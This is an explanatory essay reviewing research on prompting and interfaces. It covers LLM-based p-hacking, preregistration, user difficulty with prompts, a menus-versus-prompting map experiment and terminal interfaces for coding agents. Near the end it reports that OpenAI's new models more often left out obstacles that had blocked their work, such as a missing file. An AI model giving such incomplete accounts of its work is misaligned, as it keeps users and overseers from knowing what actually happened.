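A dishonest researcher can try several models and prompts and report whichever gives the desired result. For 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, Baumann and colleagues found at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a false positive. They could also hide 98.1 per cent of real differences and reverse 68.3 per cent of them.

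For these figures, the manipulator could choose among all 18 models, some of them very poor, giving at least 90 combinations for each task. A reviewer might reasonably object to a model with one billion parameters. With only the seven best models, a false positive was still available for 69.7 per cent of the hypotheses with no difference, and a missed effect for 68.1 per cent of those with one. This is still a serious weakness, because a reader who saw only the chosen combination would have no reason to suspect manipulation. However, the figures show only how often such manipulation is possible, and do not measure how often researchers do it.

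Another of the study's results complicates Morris's focus on prompts. Baumann and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict when labels would lead to a wrong conclusion. The prompt's level of detail and whether it included solved examples accounted for about 0.1 per cent of the variation that the model explained, compared with 20.8 per cent for the labelling task and 7.7 per cent for the accuracy of the labels. A well-written prompt therefore does little to prevent a wrong conclusion when the task is difficult or the result is borderline.

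Wording may matter more than the analysis suggests, because the statistical model explained only about 15 per cent of the total variation and did not include differences between paraphrases. If a better prompt reduced errors by making the labels more accurate, the analysis counted most of that benefit as an effect of accuracy. The result still suggests that fixing only the prompt is not enough, since a researcher could search through models instead. Morris's list of bad practices includes failing to check a prompt on other models.

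### Avoiding models, or reporting more

In *Communications of the ACM* in March 2026, Kosch and Feger advised against using language models for most data analysis. They added the term PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes", for changing a prompt until the output fits an existing hypothesis. They argued that p-hacking misuses neutral tools, whereas a language model carries biases from its training, so even a careful researcher cannot be sure of a valid result.

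Baumann and colleagues' tests of possible remedies partly support this advice. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting for the model's errors. Statistical corrections lowered the rate to the intended 5 per cent, but they could increase missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk was about 20 per cent, lower on average than with any method that used a model. The evidence doesn't support a blanket rule against models, however, because a researcher who can get very few human labels may still do better by adding a strong model's labels.

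Morris had asked journals to set reporting standards. In July 2026, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The checklist is based on a consensus among researchers. It makes omissions easier to spot, but it relies on authors to describe their prompt searches honestly.

### Registering a study before the model exists

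Pre-registration offers stronger protection in psychology than in research with language models, partly because the data do not exist when the psychologist commits to a plan. With a language model, a researcher can try a hundred prompts in private, register the one that gives the desired answer and run it again. Morris's proposed "prompt pre-registration" would not prevent this.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to close the gap. The researcher develops the study on current models, then registers the prompts, settings, analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible. The researcher then runs the registered study on the first eligible model released afterwards, which nobody could have tested in advance. In their data, the median wait for such a model would have been about ten days.

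Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether AI had written any of 100 peer reviews from 2020, when no chatbot could plausibly have written them. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day was lower in about half the pairs. The researchers used 11 combinations of prompt and settings, some of them deliberately leading, and counted a manipulation as successful if the result was at least 3 percentage points above the truth. Some of the effects had little to do with wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attributed none of the reviews to AI when it read them one at a time with a plain prompt, but 13 when it read them in batches of ten.

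On the peer reviews, 17 of the 23 successful manipulations (73.9 per cent) failed on the next model. On the diaries, 32 of 44 (72.7 per cent) failed. The researchers also pre-registered their own experiment in March 2026 and ran it on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model to appear. Of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model, six failed on Grok 4.20.

Luck probably explains many of the diary results. A coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in about 31 per cent of attempts, so a combination could easily pass the threshold once and then miss it. In Thomas and colleagues' full results, 44 of the 184 valid combinations of model and settings (24 per cent) passed. Settings that had passed on one model passed on the next 27 per cent of the time. Choosing successful settings in advance therefore gave a manipulator almost no advantage, which is the protocol's purpose.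 It did help on the peer reviews, where 26 per cent of successful manipulations carried over but only about 12 per cent of all combinations succeeded. The protocol would not stop a prompt that biases most models in the same direction.

The protocol suits studies that use a model as a tool, because one competent labeller can replace another. It suits much AI research less well. A claim about language models in general should hold for the next release, but a researcher studying how one particular model behaves cannot switch to its successor. The nearest equivalent is to run many reasonable prompts and report the full spread of results, as Baumann and colleagues recommend for labelling. Thomas and colleagues point out that researchers could still choose which prompts to include, so they would need to fix that list in advance too.

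## Whether other interfaces serve people better

Morris relied on a study of ten people for her claim that prompting confuses ordinary users. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched them try to build a tutorial chatbot on GPT-3 by writing instructions in English. Four were professional programmers, three were amateurs, and three had little or no programming experience. The researchers' software, BotDesigner, let participants check how the chatbot would respond to unexpected messages.

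Qian Yang, a co-author of the study, describes the participants' mistakes in AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for the fellowship programme that partly funded the study. They tried ideas as they thought of them but made little systematic progress. They also treated the model like a person. Writing "be succinct" three times made a short answer more likely, but people were reluctant to repeat themselves because it felt impolite, even after the researchers told them it helped.

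This supports Morris's distinction between prompting and conversation, since habits that work with people made prompting harder. It is weaker evidence about chatbot users in general, because building a chatbot requires writing instructions that will work for strangers' messages, which is harder than asking a question and reading the answer. GPT-3 was also much less capable than today's models.

### Wording and missing information

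Later research on programming students helps separate two reasons why prompts fail. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) studied 120 beginners at three institutions and found that they had trouble both writing and correcting prompts. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether beginners lacked the technical vocabulary or did not realise how much information the model needed, and concluded that the information mattered more.

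The difference matters for Morris's argument because developers can make a model less sensitive to vocabulary, but no model can reliably supply a requirement that the user left out and that can't be inferred from the context. A human programmer would have the same difficulty, but a good one would ask the user about the missing requirement.

In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) describe the wider problem that users may not know what the model can do, how to instruct it or what output to expect. For example, someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor" may not think to add that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring and plays golf.

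Researchers still describe this as a problem. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) states that users "consistently struggle" to write prompts and leave out necessary detail. But the study it cites for this is *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, so the statement is not new evidence about 2026 models.

### What a user has to be able to check

Morris wants users of an interface to know that the system has understood them. She had already developed this goal more fully with colleagues at Google in a 2023 paper that they have since revised. The current version, *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), starts from a difference between AI and older software. In a drawing program, the user chooses each operation, such as drawing a line. With generative AI, the user describes a result and the system decides how to produce it. Steering such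 a system therefore involves agreeing on what it should do, influencing how it does it, and checking what it has done.

Terry and colleagues illustrate each part with a user who asks a coding assistant to "Write a TODO app":

- **Specification alignment** means agreeing on the result. The assistant might reply that it will write the app in JavaScript and HTML, and that users will be able to add and delete tasks. The user can correct this before any work begins.
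- **Process alignment** means agreeing on the method. The assistant might name the software libraries and coding style it intends to use. A user who is learning to program might want to write some of the code personally.
- **Evaluation alignment** means helping the user check and understand the result. The assistant might add comments to the code and run the app in an isolated test environment, so that the user can see whether it works.

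An assistant could do almost all of this in a text conversation. The framework identifies what is missing when a chatbot turns a one-line request straight into a finished program, but it gives no reason to remove the text box. It also shows why better language comprehension would not be enough, since a model could understand "Write a TODO app" perfectly and still choose a programming language that the user cannot read.

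The framework works best when users already know roughly what they want. In *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue that people often turn to AI while their goals are still vague but phrase the request as a finished instruction. If a student asks for an essay before deciding what to argue, the model makes that decision and returns polished prose. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water and falls asleep, and the broom keeps working until the room floods.

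Jo and colleagues describe three resulting problems. The model may carry out a task before the user has worked out what the task should be, which they call premature execution. The user may be pleased at the time but worse off later, as when a student gets a solved problem set and learns nothing. The model's first suggestion may also limit what the user considers. Jo and colleagues partly blame the interface, since a single text box encourages one-shot requests.

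This argument challenges one of Morris's own remedies, systems that ask users about their preferences. A clarifying question helps only if the user has an answer. Jo and colleagues tried two methods for training models to collaborate or ask questions. Models trained with one method often produced complete drafts too early, and models trained with the other tended to ask generic questions that delayed useful help. These observations come from selected examples, so they don't establish how often each problem occurs.

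They propose that a system should infer what kind of task the user has and what stage they have reached, and then choose its response accordingly. It might offer several angles while a writer is still framing an essay, and write a full draft only once there is an outline. The interface would display the inferred stage and let the user go back. Because questions also cost the user time and patience, the system would try to minimise this sum:

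expected cost of a wrong response + λ × cost of asking for more context

The developer sets λ, and a higher value makes the system ask questions less often. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that people differ in how much friction they will accept and that slowing someone down for their own good can be paternalistic. An engineer who wants a routine calculation may type the same words as a student who needs a tutorial.

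In February 2025, Morris set out a broader research programme in *HCI for AGI* (Morris, 2025), calling on researchers in human-computer interaction to work on new interaction techniques and physical devices for advanced AI, and on how to evaluate it and collect data for it. She was still presenting this programme in January 2026, in a lecture at the University of Washington listed by DUB (2026), a network of human-computer interaction researchers there. The programme identifies what to build and test, but experiments are needed to show whether people do better with the alternatives.

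### An experiment with maps

The most direct comparison is Ziegler, Cao and colleagues' *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026). They asked 18 people to produce JavaScript programs that displayed interactive maps. Two-thirds were professional data journalists, and the rest were students and researchers. Half were experienced JavaScript programmers and half were near-beginners, though many of the latter were expert mapmakers.

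Each participant used three tools. The first was cartokit, in which people build a map with menus, buttons and sliders while the software writes the code. The second was cartokit with an added prompt box, which used OpenAI's GPT-5 to turn a written request into the same edits the menus could make. The third was the web version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran GPT-5 and that people directed by prompt alone. With each tool, participants had 30 minutes to reproduce a map from *The Washington Post* and then ten minutes to make any map they liked from new data. The researchers varied the order in which participants used the tools.

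| Tool | Completed the set map | Median time | Reported workload (0 to 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menus and other controls | 18 of 18 | 5 min 17 s | 4.3 |
| Controls and prompts | 18 of 18 | 7 min 11 s | 4.9 |
| Prompts alone (Copilot) | 9 of 18 | Over 30 min | 10.0 |

The difference between the two versions of cartokit may be due to chance. The researchers compared each person's times on the two versions and estimated that the one with prompts took 4 minutes 23 seconds longer, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about 2 minutes faster to 7½ minutes slower. Both versions were clearly faster than Copilot.

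When people had both controls and prompts, only 181 of their 2,946 edits (6.14 per cent) came from prompts. That percentage does not measure how useful the prompts were, because one prompt could make several edits. Participants wrote 55 prompts, about one and a half per person per task, and some wrote none.

The usual explanation was that people could already see how to do what they wanted. One expert said that describing an edit "didn't feel faster" than making it. The menus also divided the job into steps, from choosing a type of map to adjusting its colours, and people could see the effect of each step immediately. With Copilot, participants often asked for large changes at once and sometimes lost work they had already finished. One person got both sets of data to appear on the map, then asked Copilot to set the size and colour of the symbols, and the resulting program ran out of memory.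 More than half of the participants at some point got code from Copilot that displayed nothing.

Uncertainty, failures and slow responses also discouraged people from prompting. The participant who had the most trouble with the menus never used the prompt box while reproducing the set map, and explained afterwards that it was unclear whether a prompt had to be in technical terms. Ten people gave up on the prompt box after it failed or took too long to respond, some after a single failure.

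Participants still used prompts for some jobs. They asked the model to do repetitive work, such as setting the boundaries between colours on a map, which otherwise took six to nine steps. They also asked it to copy the style of one map layer to another while allowing for differences in the data. A few used it when they could not find the right control, and others tried ambitious analyses that the menus did not offer. When the model got only part of a job right, they often fixed the rest by hand. The controls helped them see what the model had changed, though not always. One participant did not notice that it had coloured a map by total votes instead of by the Democratic lead.

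Using the menus also seemed to improve people's prompts. Participants who had used cartokit before Copilot often wrote requests that followed the menus' order and used their terms. Of the four near-beginners who completed the map with Copilot, three had used cartokit first, and the fourth was a professional cartographer. These numbers are very small, but they fit Morris's argument that menus teach people what a system can do.

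### Why the result does not rank the tools

Ziegler and colleagues set out to observe how people work when they can combine clicking and prompting, and they warn that they did not aim to establish which approach is better. Several differences besides clicking versus prompting could also have affected the comparison with Copilot. Cartokit's developers built it specifically for maps and prevented its edits from producing an invalid program, whereas Copilot could write any code, including code that crashed. All 18 participants had used mapping or graphics software controlled by clicking and dragging, but only 11 had programmed with a language model before.

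The choice of task also put prompting at a disadvantage. Before the study, the researchers made sure that pasting the full task description into the prompt-based tools would not solve the task, because they wanted to watch people work on it. They repeated this check in July 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 4.8. Claude Code reproduced two of the three maps from the description alone, in roughly 7 and 12 minutes. The third took about 21 minutes and needed two corrections from a researcher who knew the data.

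Much of the 50 per cent failure rate with Copilot is therefore due to the tools available in August 2025, when the sessions began. A newer model would probably have helped the near-beginners most, since they could not repair broken code. The preference for menus may last longer. Clicking on a colour will remain easier than describing it, however well the model understands the description, and a person who delegates the whole map must still check it. But menus have this advantage only if somebody has built good controls for the task, and nothing like cartokit exists for most of what people ask a chatbot.

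### Help that arrives without a request

Morris also suggested that software should take more initiative. In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, which describes a one-week trial with 16 people. Participants could create AI "partners", choosing each one's role and when it should offer help. As they wrote, the software monitored the document and activated the relevant partners to make suggestions. The partners were meant to help people think about ideas and revision, whereas most existing tools of this kind complete the writer's sentences.

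The researchers describe the system as a technology probe, a working prototype that designers give people to learn how they might use an idea. Such a trial can show what kinds of help writers want, but not whether they write better than they would with a chatbot. Writers using the system no longer have to think of a request at the right moment, but they must decide in advance what sort of partner would be useful. That may be difficult for the people with unformed goals whom Jo and colleagues describe.

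### The case for text

Morris hoped for richer interfaces, but many programmers adopted a plainer one, the terminal, a window in which people type commands and read text. Coding agents, which read files, change code and run tests with little supervision, often work there. *Terminal Is All You Need*, a workshop paper by De Masi (March 2026), gives three reasons why the terminal suits these agents.

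A terminal suits a language model because both work in text. An agent can issue a command directly, whereas an agent operating a graphical program from screenshots must first work out what is on the screen and where to click. The requests, actions and results also appear in one readable record, so a person can see what the agent did and in what order. And because users can write in ordinary language, they no longer have to remember exact commands, which was the main difficulty of old command-line programs.

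De Masi cites experiments that support the first reason. On SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, agents with a specially designed text interface scored 10.7 percentage points higher than agents using a standard Linux command line. That result also shows that text interfaces differ in quality. De Masi's main evidence against graphical interfaces is weaker now, because it includes a 2024 test in which agents operating ordinary computer programs succeeded only 12 per cent of the time.

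The paper reports no experiment on whether people supervise agents better through a terminal. Terminal tools may be popular among programmers because programmers already work with text and can read the code an agent proposes. Someone without that training can type a request just as easily but may not be able to judge the result. De Masi accepts that the argument comes mainly from software development and that visual and spatial tasks need other interfaces, which is consistent with the map experiment.

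De Masi's examples also come close to what Morris and Terry recommended. In one, a user asks the agent to add checks to a web form. The agent lists a three-step plan and offers a choice of yes, no or edit. The user replaces one step before approving the plan. The text window thus gives the user a small menu, a chance to correct the specification and a view of the process. It still relies on prompts, but the user can find a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it.

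### Testing the forecast

Morris's forecast that people would come to see prompting as a fad has not come true so far, if prompting means typing free-form requests. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026, far more than ChatGPT had in early 2023. Such growth would be unlikely if the interface were in decline, although the figure includes people who speak to the system or upload pictures. It also doesn't show that a text box is the best interface, since many people have never had a choice.

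New products have added other ways of interacting while keeping the prompt. Google (2026) announced in July that its Gemini assistant could help people deal with comments in Google Docs. Users can type requests such as "Rewrite the introduction to address Roberta's feedback" and review the proposed edits before accepting them. The software may also offer help unprompted. The system is more constrained and proactive than the chatbots Morris criticised, but it still centres on a text box.

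The forecast holds up better if prompting means, as Morris defines it in a footnote, input that only resembles ordinary language. Newer models are less sensitive to wording on many tasks, and people have less need for the tricks that once improved results. Someone who asks once, politely and in plain English, may now get a good answer. But the change is incomplete, and most of the evidence for it comes from benchmarks, where researchers write the questions. Studies of untrained people using the models of late 2026 would be a better test.

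Written instructions remain central to how developers control their models. The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. The Spec states what OpenAI intends, but the company's tests provide an example of instructions changing behaviour. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

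That example counts partly against the forecast even on Morris's own definition. A competent colleague would usually report a missing file without being told to, but OpenAI had to spell that out. The added instructions may still be in ordinary English, with no need for special wording.
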